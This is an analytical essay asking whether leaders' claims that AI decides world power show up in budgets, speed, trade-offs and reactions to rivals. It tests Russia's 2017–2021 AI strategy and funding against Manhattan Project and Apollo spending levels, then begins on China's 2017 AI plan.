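# Do government leaders act on their claims that AI is strategically decisive?

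## How to tell whether a leader acts on a stated belief about AI

Since 2017, several presidents and prime ministers have claimed that artificial intelligence (AI) will greatly affect the balance of power between states. Vladimir Putin said in September 2017, "Whoever becomes the leader in this sphere will become the ruler of the world." A leader who believes such a claim should behave differently from one who doesn't, and the difference should show in what the government funds, what it forbids, and what it is willing to lose. Comparing speeches with budgets isn't enough to find that difference, partly because leaders who talk this way are usually making more than one claim.

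### Three claims that leaders run together

A leader may claim that AI matters a great deal, that it will decide which state dominates the rest, or that it endangers everyone, including whoever develops it first. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* quotes Putin's remark with the two sentences before it, and that forty-word passage contains all three claims. They are separate beliefs and call for different policies.

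Someone who believes only that AI matters a great deal can see it as a general-purpose technology like electricity, whose benefits come from wide use across the economy over decades. The sensible policy is then to promote adoption by training teachers and clerks, helping small firms buy the tools, securing the power supply and setting rules on data. The government doesn't much mind if some of the best products come from abroad, and it has no reason to launch a crash programme because there is no finishing line to reach before other countries. A leader who sincerely holds this belief would therefore set a modest AI budget and move at an unhurried pace. Even artificial general intelligence (AGI) can fit this view. Definitions vary, but AGI here means AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all mental work. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps,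 Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers from the RAND Corporation and the University of Pennsylvania, the political scientist Sarah Kreps treats AGI as "cognitive infrastructure" that could improve prediction and reduce misunderstandings between states.

The claim about domination is much stronger. It holds that AI is strategically decisive, meaning that the country leading in AI would gain lasting power over its rivals or, in the strong form, a decisive strategic advantage that nobody can undo. Leopold Aschenbrenner holds something close to this. In *The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he calls the coming systems "an utterly decisive military technology" and expects the US government to start asking whether it needs a Manhattan Project for AGI. Berg and Ho (2025) report in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* that the US-China Economic and Security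 Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI its top recommendation in November 2024. Such a program is roughly what to expect from a country that believes AI is decisive and has a real chance of leading. That country concentrates money, hurries, guards its secrets and keeps the key tools away from rivals. A country with no chance of leading has to act differently, for example by allying with a likely winner or trying to slow the winner down. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the RAND collection, points out that fear of a rival's breakthrough could motivate a preventive attack even if the breakthrough were imaginary.

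A leader can also think AI is very important for armies without believing it is strategically decisive. James Fearon argues in the same collection that AGI would not free any state from the threat of nuclear retaliation. Nobody could test a disarming first strike in the real world, and the defender has decoys, randomised movements, systems cut off from any network and other ways of delivering a warhead. If he is right, even a huge lead in AI would not let one nuclear power safely invade another. A nuclear-armed state's leader who agrees with him has a decent reason not to race, and outsiders would be wrong to call that hypocrisy.

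It is less obvious what a leader who sees AI as a shared danger should do, because that belief could justify either restraint or speed. Restraint is the more natural guess, and could include limits on the country's own developers, inspection, and a deal with rivals. Miles Brundage, a specialist in AI policy, thinks competition is already pushing companies to cut corners, and he wants verifiable baseline standards. Kreps, who also worries about war, thinks the main danger lies in a long, murky period before AGI arrives, and that a faster and more open race might be safer. A leader who believes AI is both dangerous and decisive has reasons to build and to negotiate, and could sincerely do some of each.

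### Cheap talk and costly action

A leader gives up almost nothing by making any of these claims. Cheap talk is a statement that has no consequences for the speaker if it is false or if no action follows. A costly action is a step that a leader would be unlikely to take without holding the stated belief, because it sacrifices money, trade, votes or some other goal.

A man who tells his neighbours that the river will flood this winter loses nothing if the winter is dry. If he also pays a builder £8,000 for a wall around his house, the neighbours learn more about whether he believes it, since a man who expected a dry winter would probably have kept the money. He could instead promise the whole street, in writing, that he will buy pumps when the water rises. The promise costs him nothing today, but he would suffer for breaking it later.

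These two moves correspond to the two kinds of signal in Fearon (1997), *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*. A state sinks costs when it takes them on up front, as when it mobilises troops. It ties its hands when its leader sets up a future penalty for backing down, usually the anger of voters at home. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, traces the second idea to the economist Thomas Schelling in the 1950s. Fearon was explaining how one state convinces another that it will fight. Inferring a belief about technology from a government's conduct applies the same logic more loosely, but an act is still informative to the extent that somebody without the belief would not have done it.

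Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a president believes AI is decisive. If 90% of presidents who believe this would give a grand speech about AI, and 80% of those who don't would also give one because such speeches are popular, then a speech raises the probability of belief only to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.8), or about 53%. If 60% of believers would ban a profitable export, but only 20% of disbelievers would, then a ban raises the probability from 50% to 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.2), or 75%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why conduct is better evidence of belief than speeches.

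Expensive conduct can still mislead. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, but he noted that real cases don't always fit. *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (Slantchev 2005) offers one reason. Mobilising an army is a sunk cost, but it also raises the chance of winning if war comes, and leaders can bluff in a model that includes both effects. The same could easily be true of AI, because a data centre is useful to a government whether or not AI is strategically decisive.

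Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, sorts costs by when they fall and whether they depend on what the sender does next, which adds two more kinds. A sender pays reducible costs at once but can offset them later by following through. Installment costs are fixed costs that fall due in the future, such as the upkeep of a foreign military base. Quek observes that when the United States announces a new base, it sinks no costs until construction starts. Some installments are also never paid. A five-year AI fund is a promise of this kind, so it is little more than talk on the day a government announces it.

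Quek also ran experiments on how observers judge such signals. For sunk, tied-hands and installment costs, a low-cost signal was no more credible than a costless one, and credibility jumped only when the cost was high. This doesn't settle what any sender believes, but it does suggest treating small gestures with suspicion. In a survey experiment with members of Israel's parliament, Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018) found that legislators considered both of Fearon's signals credible, but how credible depended on their views of foreign policy. Hawks and doves could therefore disagree about the sincerity of the same AI budget, which is a good reason to choose the tests before looking at the record.

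CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, has applied these ideas to AI. It counts a public policy statement or a vote in an international body as tying hands, and a large investment in testing facilities as sinking costs. CSET also warns that private companies do much of the innovating and may have different goals from their governments. That makes it harder to infer a government's beliefs from its country's AI industry.

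A leader's words can still be evidence of what he believes. Trager's *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* shows how a threat can carry information even when making it takes no resources. States know that a threat changes how others see them and that others may react badly, so a state that threatens anyway reveals something about its resolve. Similarly, a president who says publicly that AI will decide who rules the world gives every rival a reason to speed up its own AI work. He may not have considered that, but if he did and spoke anyway, his words deserve a little more weight than a statement that carried no such risk.

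### Four tests

Four questions turn this into something one can check against a government's record.

1. How much money did the government spend? The sum means little by itself, so the comparison has to be with the size of the economy and with the other things the government buys. Heavy, concentrated spending fits the decisive claim. Thinner spending on schools, power lines and public services fits the view of AI as a general-purpose technology.
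2. How fast did it move? What counts is the time from the claim to the first large step, and whether officials went faster than that government normally goes. If a ministry takes three years to set up a committee, and always takes three years to set up a committee, then the leader has not treated AI as special.
3. What other goals did it give up? This is often the most informative question, since money spent at home buys jobs and grateful voters as well as AI. Export controls, the legal limits on selling chips, chip-making machines or related technology to other countries, cost a country's own firms sales and invite retaliation. A leader who thought AI an ordinary industry would need some other motive for them.
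4. How did it respond to rivals? Racing means spending more, moving faster or accepting more risk because a rival is thought to be doing so. A believer in the decisive claim should react sharply when a rival pulls ahead. A believer in adoption may simply buy the rival's product, and a believer in shared danger may pick up the telephone.

The answers can conflict. A government might spend heavily but give up nothing else, or impose painful export controls while spending little of its own money. Averaging the answers into one score would hide these conflicts, which are often the interesting part.

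### Announced, budgeted and spent

A government's "AI funding" can mean the amount a leader announced, the amount the government budgeted, or the amount it spent. The share delivered is the amount spent, or the amount budgeted if spending is unknown, divided by the amount announced for the same purpose and period.

Suppose a president announces $10 billion for AI over five years, parliament allots $6 billion, and after five years the ministries have paid out $4 billion. The share delivered is 40%. If only the budget is public, the best available figure is 60%, which overstates delivery. Two years into the plan, dividing spending so far by the full five-year promise would understate delivery, so the comparison has to be with the part of the promise due by then. Relabelling old programmes as AI also raises the share delivered without adding any AI work.

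Private investment should be counted separately from government spending, because a leader can announce an investment that a company is funding entirely. The company's spending shows that its managers expect a profit, but it is weak evidence of the leader's beliefs unless the government paid for part of it or gave something up to attract it. State-owned investment funds are harder to classify, because a leader can direct them and may also want a return.

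Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that companies' capital spending on AI is now close to $1 trillion a year. This makes a small public budget harder to interpret. If companies are already building the data centres, even a leader who firmly believes AI is strategically decisive might concentrate on permits and power stations and let companies pay for the rest.

### A yardstick from the Manhattan Project and Apollo

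Two American programmes give a rough idea of how much a government would spend on a technology it thought decisive. In *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, a study for the US Congressional Research Service, Stine (2009) found that the atomic bomb project and the Moon landings each cost 0.4% of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the economy produces in a year, at their peak.

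FRED's *Quick Reference Tables*, from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, give American GDP for 2025 as $30.76 trillion, so Apollo's 0.4% share would be about $123 billion. With GDP at $32.5 trillion, the annual rate for the second quarter of 2026, it would be $130 billion. For a country with a $3 trillion economy, it would be $12 billion a year. Berg and Ho did the same calculation in July 2025 and got $122 billion. They also give a larger Apollo figure, 0.8% of GDP, which counts all of NASA's spending. By Stine's numbers, NASA spent one and a half times as much as Apollo alone in 1966, so counting all of NASA explains only part of the difference.

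The bomb took 1.0% of the federal budget and Apollo took 2.2%, a wider gap than between their shares of GDP. Federal spending was a much larger part of the economy at the bomb project's peak, so the same share of GDP was a smaller share of the budget. Share of GDP measures what the country gave up, while share of the budget comes closer to measuring the government's priorities.

Stine's third case, energy research, is perhaps the most useful for AI. In April 1977 President Jimmy Carter said that, apart from preventing war, the energy crisis was the greatest challenge Americans would face in their lifetimes, and that meeting it would be the "moral equivalent of war." Federal research on energy technology peaked at 0.1% of GDP, a quarter of the level for the atomic bomb and the Moon landing. The lower spending doesn't necessarily mean Carter was insincere. Energy research had several conflicting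 goals and its products had to sell in a market, whereas the bomb and the Moon landing each had a single goal and the government as the customer. AI resembles energy in these respects at least as much as it resembles the bomb.

Spending 0.4% of GDP is a useful reference point but a poor minimum standard. Public spending near that level would be strong evidence that a government takes seriously the claim that AI is decisive. Spending far below it is weaker evidence that the government does not, especially where private firms pay. The figure is also for a peak year, and spending takes years to peak. Congress decided to fund Apollo in 1961, and the program's funding peaked in 1966.

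### Why delay alone proves little

The Manhattan Project began so slowly that some of the people who wanted it thought the president wasn't interested. In a letter to Franklin Roosevelt dated 2 August 1939, Albert Einstein warned that a uranium bomb was conceivable and that Germany might be working on one. Alexander Sachs, an economist who advised Roosevelt informally, did not deliver it until 11 October because war had broken out, according to the FDR Library's *Einstein Letter* (2011). Leo Szilard, the physicist who had helped Einstein write the letter, and his colleagues took the wait as evidence that Roosevelt did not take the threat seriously, according to the US Department of Energy's *Einstein's Letter*. When Sachs met him, Roosevelt was at first noncommittal and worried about finding the money, but over breakfast the next morning he agreed to explore the idea.

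Roosevelt set up a committee, which allocated its first money in February 1940. This was only $6,000 for research at Columbia University, half from the Army and half from the Navy, according to the Department of Energy's *Committee on Uranium*. The *Smyth Report*, reproduced by Atomic Archive as *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, gives the same sum. Private foundations were still paying for most of the work. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the government's pace failed to convince scientists that their research had high priority.

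The large decisions came two years later. On 9 October 1941 Roosevelt told Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research, to move as fast as possible but not to go beyond research and development. Roosevelt gave his handwritten "OK" on 19 January 1942, after Pearl Harbor. By that spring the project had plenty of money but too little time, according to the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*. Stine dates the final approval to December 1942. The project eventually cost $2.2 billion, about fifteen times the original estimate of $148 million.

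Roosevelt's early spending on atomic research was a poor guide to what he would do later, whether or not he was already convinced that a bomb mattered. In February 1940 the spending was small enough to make him look like a sceptic. The Department of Energy's historians believe he approved the first research because he would not risk letting Hitler alone have such a bomb. But they knew the outcome when they wrote, and the dates fit equally well if Roosevelt was mildly concerned in 1939 and became convinced in 1941, when a British study reported that a bomb was feasible and Vannevar Bush brought him the findings.

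The American steps toward an atomic bomb grew larger, and the big ones followed new evidence or new danger. This pattern is a better sign that a leader is acting on a belief than the size of the first grant. The case also gives a very rough idea of how long to wait. Roosevelt's "OK" came about two and a half years after the date of Einstein's letter, and final approval came another eleven months later. By that timeline, a leader who called AI decisive in September 2017 would have had until 2020 or early 2021 before inaction began to count heavily against him. This is one case, and a world war sped it up, so a peacetime government might reasonably take longer.

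### What conduct cannot prove

A leader's conduct is evidence of belief but can't prove it, because a leader who doesn't hold the belief might take almost any of the same steps for other reasons, such as creating jobs, gaining prestige or satisfying a lobby that wants subsidies. In the earlier arithmetic, this means the share of disbelievers who would take the same step is never zero. Inaction is also ambiguous, because a sincere leader may lack the money to act, or parliament may refuse to approve it. A president and a finance minister may also hold different beliefs, in which case the budget reflects a compromise between them.

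Secrecy is the hardest problem, since the method starts from public claims and relies on public records, and the Manhattan Project had neither. Stine describes how the Secretary of War discouraged members of Congress from asking about it. In February 1944, congressional leaders gave the War Department something like a blank cheque while knowing almost nothing about the project. An outsider searching the published American budgets in 1943 for signs that Roosevelt believed in the atomic bomb would probably have found none.

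## Putin's 2017 statement and Russia's follow-through, 2017–2021

Putin made his remark about AI on 1 September 2017, the first day of the Russian school year, at a televised "open lesson" in Yaroslavl, north-east of Moscow. The theme was "Russia Focused on the Future". According to Kremlin.ru's *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017), participants watched videos about telemedicine, nuclear icebreakers and a launch centre for super-heavy rockets. The Kremlin expected more than a million schoolchildren to follow online. RIA News' *President of Russia* (2017) announced the lesson alongside a careers forum, where employers such as the state nuclear corporation Rosatom would help talented pupils choose a profession.

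### What Putin said

GantNews has the fullest English version of Putin's statement. He called AI the future "not only of Russia but of all of mankind" and said it brought huge opportunities along with threats that are hard to foresee. He added, "Whoever becomes the leader in this sphere will become the ruler of the world." *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World* (Meyer, 2017) quotes the same sentence from the Russian state-funded broadcaster RT.

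Putin went on to say that no single "pair of hands" should have a monopoly, though people who quote him usually leave this out. In AP's *Putin* (2017), he calls a monopoly "strongly undesirable". He said that if Russia became the leader, "we will share our technology with the rest of the world", as it already did with nuclear technology. AAP's *Putin* (2017) also reports his prediction that drones will fight future wars and that a side whose drones are destroyed will have to surrender.

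Putin's promise to share AI is hard to reconcile with his claim that whoever leads in it will rule the world. A leader who means to give everyone such a powerful technology is either very generous or doubts that the power would last. His comparison to nuclear technology suggests that he may have meant to share only part of it, since Russia sells reactors abroad but keeps its warheads. In any case, the promise committed Russia to little, because it applied only if Russia won a contest in which it was far behind.

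### Was it a policy statement?

On its own, the remark is poor evidence of Russian policy. Kremlin.ru's transcript covers Putin's opening remarks, which don't mention AI. He listed promising career fields, including space exploration, energy, transport, biology and cognitive science. He said he could have discussed economic principles and international relations, but "today is not the time and place for this." Sherwin (2017), in *Putin lectures Russian schoolchildren*, reports that Putin lectured for half an hour and also took questions, so the line about AI probably came up in conversation with the pupils.

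Putin had other reasons to be there. Alexander Baunov of the Carnegie centre in Moscow told Sherwin that the lesson was "of course" part of the campaign for the March 2018 presidential election. Many young Russians had joined protests against corruption that spring, and Baunov thought the Kremlin wanted to show a different kind of young person. Petrella, Miller and Cooper (2021) write in *Russia's Artificial Intelligence Strategy* that Russia "declared its entry into a global race" with Putin's remark, but they seem to read far too much into it.

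Still, Putin kept returning to the subject, often in more formal settings. Nocetti (2020), in *The Outsider*, a study for the French think tank Ifri, says he repeated the prophecy many times. In his February 2019 address to parliament, he discussed Russia's need to catch up in AI, and that November he told a conference in Moscow that AI was a "source of colossal power". At the same conference in 2020, he called AI the basis of humanity's next leap forward, according to extracts in consult-cct.ru's *Человек должен контролировать машины* ("Man must control machines"). Whatever he meant in Yaroslavl, by 2019 he was making strong claims about AI as head of state, so it is fair to compare them with what his government did.

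### Two years without a strategy

Some Russian organisations were using AI before Putin spoke. State-owned Sberbank, the country's largest bank, set up a venture fund in 2016 that invested partly in AI. Yandex, the largest Russian technology company, launched the voice assistant Alice in 2017. Petrella and colleagues found that such projects met the organisations' own needs and were not part of any government programme.

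The government's first major proposal on AI came from the Ministry of Defence in March 2018, six months after Putin told schoolchildren that AI would decide who rules the world. Its ten points included a national AI centre, a laboratory, wargames and an annual conference. In May 2018 Putin issued decrees that set national goals up to 2024, including raising life expectancy to 78, halving poverty and spreading digital technology through the economy. The last of these goals led to the Digital Economy National Project. AI was one of seven technologies in part of that project, with roughly the same standing as 5G, robotics, virtual reality, blockchain, quantum computing and new production methods.

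Putin ordered a separate AI strategy in February 2019 and signed it on 10 October 2019, 25 months after the lesson. Nocetti counts Russia as the 30th country to adopt one and says the signing ended two years of speculation about why the authorities were so slow.

The strategy runs to 2030 and says that Russia should become one of the world leaders in AI. Its numerical target was much more modest. Russia's share of the world AI market was to rise from 0.2% in 2018 to 1.8% in 2024, a ninefold increase that still would not have made it a market leader. Most of the document deals with research, training, access to data and the use of AI in industry, health care, education and public services. It leaves out defence, and Nocetti notes that it says little about international competition, which it treats mainly as an economic matter. This is the kind of plan one would expect from a government that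 sees AI as a general-purpose technology.

Sources disagree about whether the decree came with funding. Nocetti writes that it raised the AI budget from $1.3 billion to $6.1 billion, whereas Petrella and colleagues say the strategy was vague and lacked information on funding. The $6.1 billion figure may come from a different document, an AI "roadmap" that the government approved the same month. The roadmap called for 392 billion roubles, about $6.1 billion at that winter's exchange rate, of which only 57 billion roubles were to come from the state budget.

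### A bank takes the lead

Sberbank wrote that roadmap. The government had asked state-owned companies to draft plans for various digital technologies and had assigned AI to Sberbank. The bank then prepared the national strategy, and later wrote the policy document for a "federal project" meant to carry out the strategy.

Russia had reasons for choosing a bank to lead on a technology that supposedly decides world power, though the choice seems odd. Sberbank's chief executive, German Gref, is a former economy minister who is close to Putin, and many Russians credit him with using technology to modernise a sluggish Soviet-style institution. Petrella and colleagues suggest that some officials may also have wanted to stop the military and security services from dominating AI investment. Nocetti reports speculation that the Kremlin hoped to extract information about voters from the bank's data.

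In February 2020 the roadmap's total fell to 244 billion roubles, although the state's part rose to 91 billion. Sberbank said it was ready to provide 112 billion and planned to put almost half of that, 55 billion, into AI for its own business. Petrella and colleagues think it would probably have made these investments anyway. If so, a large part of the national AI effort was a bank upgrading its own systems, which is very weak evidence of what Putin believed.

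Yandex was the obvious alternative. Its Alice had 77% of the Russian market for voice assistants, and by February 2020 its self-driving cars had covered two million miles. But Yandex was private, and Putin had insinuated that the Americans who helped found it and sat on its board were agents of foreign influence. In 2019 a bill in parliament would have capped foreign ownership of "key internet resources" at 20%, which could have forced Yandex to sell itself to a state firm. In a deal that November, Yandex set up a foundation to represent the Kremlin's interests, with two board seats and the power to block the sale of more than 10% of the shares, and the bill was dropped. Yandex contributed to the national strategy but never applied to draft a roadmap, which Petrella and colleagues attribute to its relationship with the Kremlin.

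The Kremlin trusted Rostec, the state conglomerate that makes most of Russia's military equipment, but Rostec was more interested in other technologies. When the government invited bids to write the roadmaps, Rostec's subsidiaries applied for 5G, blockchain, quantum technology, robotics components, the industrial internet and big data, but not for AI. Rostec did pay for AI where the security services had an immediate use for it. In 2018 one of its subsidiaries bought 12.5% of NtechLab, whose facial recognition software reportedly led police to detain almost 180 people at that year's World Cup. By January 2020, Nocetti reports, Moscow had a network of 175,000 facial recognition cameras.

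### The 2020 budget cut

The federal project was the part of the plan with its own line in the state budget, so its funding is the clearest test of how much the government cared. ICT.Moscow's *Developers of "Artificial Intelligence" federal project reduced its budget* (2020) summarises a report in the newspaper Kommersant on a deputy minister's letter to other federal bodies, dated 13 August 2020. At the start of the year, officials had proposed a total of 125 billion roubles for the project, about 90 billion of it from the state. In the letter, state funding was 22.4 billion, about a quarter of the state funding first proposed.

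The ministry denied that this was a cut. It said that it was "changing the approach to budgeting" and that the 22.4 billion was only the "central part", for development costs. Other federal bodies, it said, would pay for the rest from their own digitisation budgets.

There is some evidence for this reply. The Russian government's *Паспорт федерального проекта "Искусственный интеллект"* (2020), the project's official charter, required half of federal executive bodies to carry out AI measures under their own digital programmes in 2021, and all of them from 2022. At least one ministry spent its own money. According to TV BRICS's *Russian Ministry of Education and Science has allocated 1.5 billion rubles*, the science ministry gave 1.5 billion roubles to AI research and teaching in 2021. One of the 24 projects it supported was a "neurotechnological platform" to improve education at a university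 in southern Russia.

Other bodies had to find about 68 billion roubles to restore the original plan. At its 2021 rate, the science ministry would have spent 6 billion over the project's four years, less than a tenth of that amount. Other ministries may have paid for more. But under the charter, the science ministry and the Russian Academy of Sciences also had to adjust their existing research programmes to meet the project's targets for AI papers. Some of the money from "other budgets" was therefore probably money that Russia was already spending on science.

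The project's final budget was close to the figure in the letter. *National strategy*, a page from what appears to be a copy of the government's AI portal, lists 24.1 billion roubles from the budget and 5.1 billion from elsewhere. Petrella and colleagues report 29.4 billion of federal money when the government approved the project in late August 2020, which is so close to the sum of those figures that it may include the outside money. The 24.1 billion is about 27% of the 90 billion that officials had proposed, but that percentage measures follow-through only if their proposal counts as an announcement. Putin himself doesn't seem to have promised the 90 billion in public.

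Only part of the money was due by 2023. ICT.Moscow's *Almost $218 million will be spent on the federal project "Artificial Intelligence"* (2020) lists a draft budget of $54 million for 2021, $86 million for 2022 and $78 million for 2023. The government published the details in January 2021 in the Russian Ministry of Economic Development's *Draft Resolutions have been Prepared Concerning the Allocation of 16.5 Billion Rubles* (2021).

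| Purpose (billion roubles) | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI research centres | 1.2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| Grants to small firms and developers | 1.4 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 5.1 |
| Pilot projects in priority industries | 0.74 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 3.9 |
| Courses and student projects | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.91 |
| A centre to oversee the project | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| Hackathons and lectures | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.49 |
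| Publicity to raise confidence in AI | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| All seven | 3.9 | 6.6 | 6.0 | 16.5 |

These are budgeted sums, and actual payments in 2021 may well have been lower. The contest for the research grants opened only on 15 July, according to Skoltech's *Russian Government Announces Competitive Selection of AI Research Centers* (2021). Realnoe Vremya's *Vyacheslav Fedulov*, an interview about the project, puts the centres' grants for the year at 900 million roubles, a quarter less than in the January draft. The best available figure for 2021 is therefore an upper estimate of 5.4 billion roubles, or about $71 million. It combines the project's 3.9 billion with the science ministry's 1.5 billion and assumes that the two don't overlap.

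### Military AI

A government that thought AI decisive might put most of its AI money into weapons without disclosing it, so the civilian budget could omit the most important evidence. Nocetti believes that the defence sector dominated both basic AI research and applications in Russia. Petrella and colleagues give Sberbank the central role, but they looked mainly at the official strategy, and the two accounts may describe different kinds of work.

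The known funding is small. Petrella and colleagues cite open-source estimates that the defence ministry was spending as little as $12 million to $36 million a year on AI research, and they warn that classification makes this hard to check. The Foundation for Advanced Research, which Russia created in 2012 as its answer to the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, had about $60 million a year for all its projects, compared with about $3 billion for DARPA. The foundation worked on image recognition and extracting information from large data sets, but from 2015 it concentrated on military robots.

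The most visible new investment was ERA, a military research campus at Anapa on the Black Sea, which opened in June 2018. It brought together 12 companies and almost 600 researchers, a number that was expected to grow to 2,000. Nocetti had doubts about its prospects because Skolkovo, the civilian technology hub near Moscow, had done poorly at getting the state and private companies to work together.

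Nocetti writes that Russia's armed forces developed and tested many platforms with AI components over the five years to 2020, notably in Syria, and experimented with automated grenade launchers, mortars and disposable drones. It is often unclear how much AI these systems contained. Russian officials, like others, tended to confuse AI with automation, and until 2018 they generally described such work as robotics.

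Much of the rest was for show. In 2017 the arms maker Kalashnikov announced a combat module that could use neural networks to identify targets and decide what to do about them. Manufacturers and the press said that fighter jets and a jamming system called Bylina used AI. One analyst expected Bylina to be 40–50% more effective than existing equipment. Nocetti judges that officials were keen to show off such systems but had not necessarily proved that they worked.

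Putin's claim about AI also probably caused little of this. In September 2015, two years before the lesson in Yaroslavl, the defence ministry adopted its plan to automate 30% of its military platforms by 2025. Russia's long effort to modernise its forces and catch up with the United States better explains its military robots. In the autumn of 2018 Russia also sided with the United States and helped to block any move towards a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, which shows that it wanted to keep the option of using them.

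### How Russia compared with the United States and China

Petrella and colleagues put the US Department of Defense's unclassified spending on AI at $7.4 billion a year, about 200 to 600 times the estimates for the Russian defense ministry. For China, they cite a plan to spend $150 billion through 2030. These figures aren't very comparable, because the Russian one excludes secret spending and the Chinese one is a plan covering more than a decade, which Petrella and colleagues concede may be an overestimate. But they reasonably argue that no plausible correction would close a gap this large.

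Russia's small private AI sector widened its gap with China and the United States. Russia had 193 AI start-ups in 2020, compared with 1,226 in China and 8,161 in the United States. Russian developers earned about a quarter as much as American developers. More than 100,000 Russians a year were moving abroad for better pay, and political interference in the courts deterred investors.

### Applying the four tests

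Russia's economy was somewhat under $2 trillion a year in this period, so spending Apollo's 0.4% of GDP would have meant roughly $7 billion a year. The $71 million for 2021 is about 1% of that. The government also spread the money over small firms, pilot projects, courses and hackathons, whereas a crash programme would have concentrated it. Both facts suggest that the government saw AI as useful for the economy. Even the original plan of 90 billion roubles over four years came to only about $300 million a year, or 4% of the Apollo level.

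Russia does slightly better on speed than its critics allow. Its strategy came 25 months after Putin's 2017 lesson, and the federal project started on 1 January 2021, 40 months after the lesson. Roosevelt also took about 40 months to get from Einstein's letter to final approval of the bomb project, so the delay alone shouldn't count for much. It matters more that the federal project shrank before it began, whereas Roosevelt's commitments grew as the evidence improved.

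There is little evidence that the Kremlin gave up anything for the sake of AI. When the pandemic hit, officials proposed cutting 92 billion roubles from the digital programme for 2021–2023, including funding for AI. Their distrust of Yandex, Russia's best AI company, also kept them from making use of it.

Russia seemed to be trying to catch up with its rivals rather than race them. Nocetti thinks the real goal may have been a place among the top five AI powers, together with "technological sovereignty", meaning less dependence on foreign suppliers. Yet Russia worked with China, one of the two leading AI powers. NtechLab developed a camera with the Chinese firm Dahua in 2019, and the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology opened a joint laboratory with Huawei in March 2020. For chips, Russia continued to rely on American, Taiwanese and South Korean equipment.

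### The case that Russia acted within its means

A defender of Putin could say all this was sensible. Russia had few AI companies and a small electronics industry focused on military production, had been under Western sanctions since 2014, and was steadily losing skilled people. It had no realistic chance of outspending the United States or China, and trying would have wasted money. A country in that position should train people, adopt what others invent, keep some expertise in areas such as facial recognition and military robotics, and hope that nobody gets a monopoly. Putin did say in Yaroslavl that a monopoly would be undesirable, so his government's conduct fits his whole remark better than it fits the famous sentence alone.

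The cheap measures may have worked, by the government's own count. The charter aimed to raise the number of Russian papers at top AI conferences from 33 in 2019 to 90 in 2024, support six research centres and teach every school pupil a module on AI. The science ministry's *В 2024 году публикации по теме «Искусственный интеллект» превысили контрольные значения* reports 165 articles in leading journals in 2024, against a plan of 90, and 111 papers at top conferences. Paper counts are a weak measure of what a country can build, but these results indicate that the government took some action.

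I find this defence persuasive on why Russia didn't race, but much less so on the budget cut. The original proposal would have cost about a sixtieth of 1% of GDP each year, which Russia could have afforded even during the pandemic if its president had thought world power depended on it. Poverty doesn't explain the treatment of Yandex either, since giving the company a leading role would have cost the budget very little. The Kremlin still left Sberbank in charge after gaining board seats and a veto at Yandex in November 2019, so the choice is also hard to explain by a wish to control the firms building a decisive technology.

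## National AI plans and their budgets in China, the United States and elsewhere, 2017–2021

China's cabinet, the State Council, released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 20 July 2017, six weeks before Putin spoke in Yaroslavl. The plan set targets for the size of China's AI industry but no budget. About a year later, an American general predicted that Chinese spending on AI would reach at least $70 billion by 2020.

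### What the Chinese plan claimed and aimed for

China's AI plan, translated in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), makes all three of the claims that leaders tend to combine. It describes AI as "a new focus of international competition" and "a new engine of economic development", and it warns of dangers ranging from lost jobs to trouble in international relations. Its goal of gaining a first-mover advantage presents AI as a contest, though in milder terms than Putin's.

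Much of the plan concerns hospitals, pensions, pollution and the courts. It also presents AI as a way for officials to notice "group cognition and psychological changes" early enough to keep society stable. A government could want AI for these purposes even if it had no foreign rivals.

| By | Aim | Core AI industry (yuan) | Related industries (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Keep pace with the most advanced countries | 150 billion ($22 billion) | 1 trillion ($145 billion) |
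| 2025 | Lead the world in some technologies and uses | 400 billion ($58 billion) | 5 trillion ($725 billion) |
| 2030 | Become the world's main centre of AI innovation | 1 trillion ($145 billion) | 10 trillion ($1.45 trillion) |

China's core AI industry would have to grow about 21% a year for ten years, from $22 billion to $145 billion (at 6.9 yuan to the dollar). The drafters admitted that China was behind in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips.

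These sums are officials' targets for the size of the industries, not government spending, but people easily confuse the two. The $150 billion that Petrella and colleagues described as a Chinese spending plan is probably the trillion-yuan industry target, since a trillion yuan was worth about that much in 2017.

### How the plan worked without a budget

Under the plan, officials were to "fully use existing finances" and let the market play the dominant role in allocating resources. Research would follow a "1 + N" arrangement, combining a new scientific mega-project on basic theory and shared technologies (the "1") with AI work inside existing programmes (the "N"), such as the natural science foundation's grants and an older mega-project on chips and software. A new office in the science ministry was to oversee implementation, with yearly assessments.

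The plan mattered mostly because officials and companies learned from it what the leadership wanted. A ministry that learns AI is a national priority has a reason to shift some of its money and write its own plan. The industry ministry wrote one within five months, and DigiChina's *Translation* of this action plan for 2018–2020 includes concrete measures of progress. Provincial governors have a similar reason to back local AI companies, and companies have a reason to describe their products as AI when they apply for grants.

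This costs a central government little, because others pay most of the bill. It also makes total spending very hard to determine, since each payer may count old work as new. In *A Tentative Framework for Examining U.S. and Chinese Expenditures*, Colvin, Babou and colleagues (2019) found it unclear how much of the announced Chinese money was actually being spent, or whether it came from Beijing, local governments, companies or private investors.

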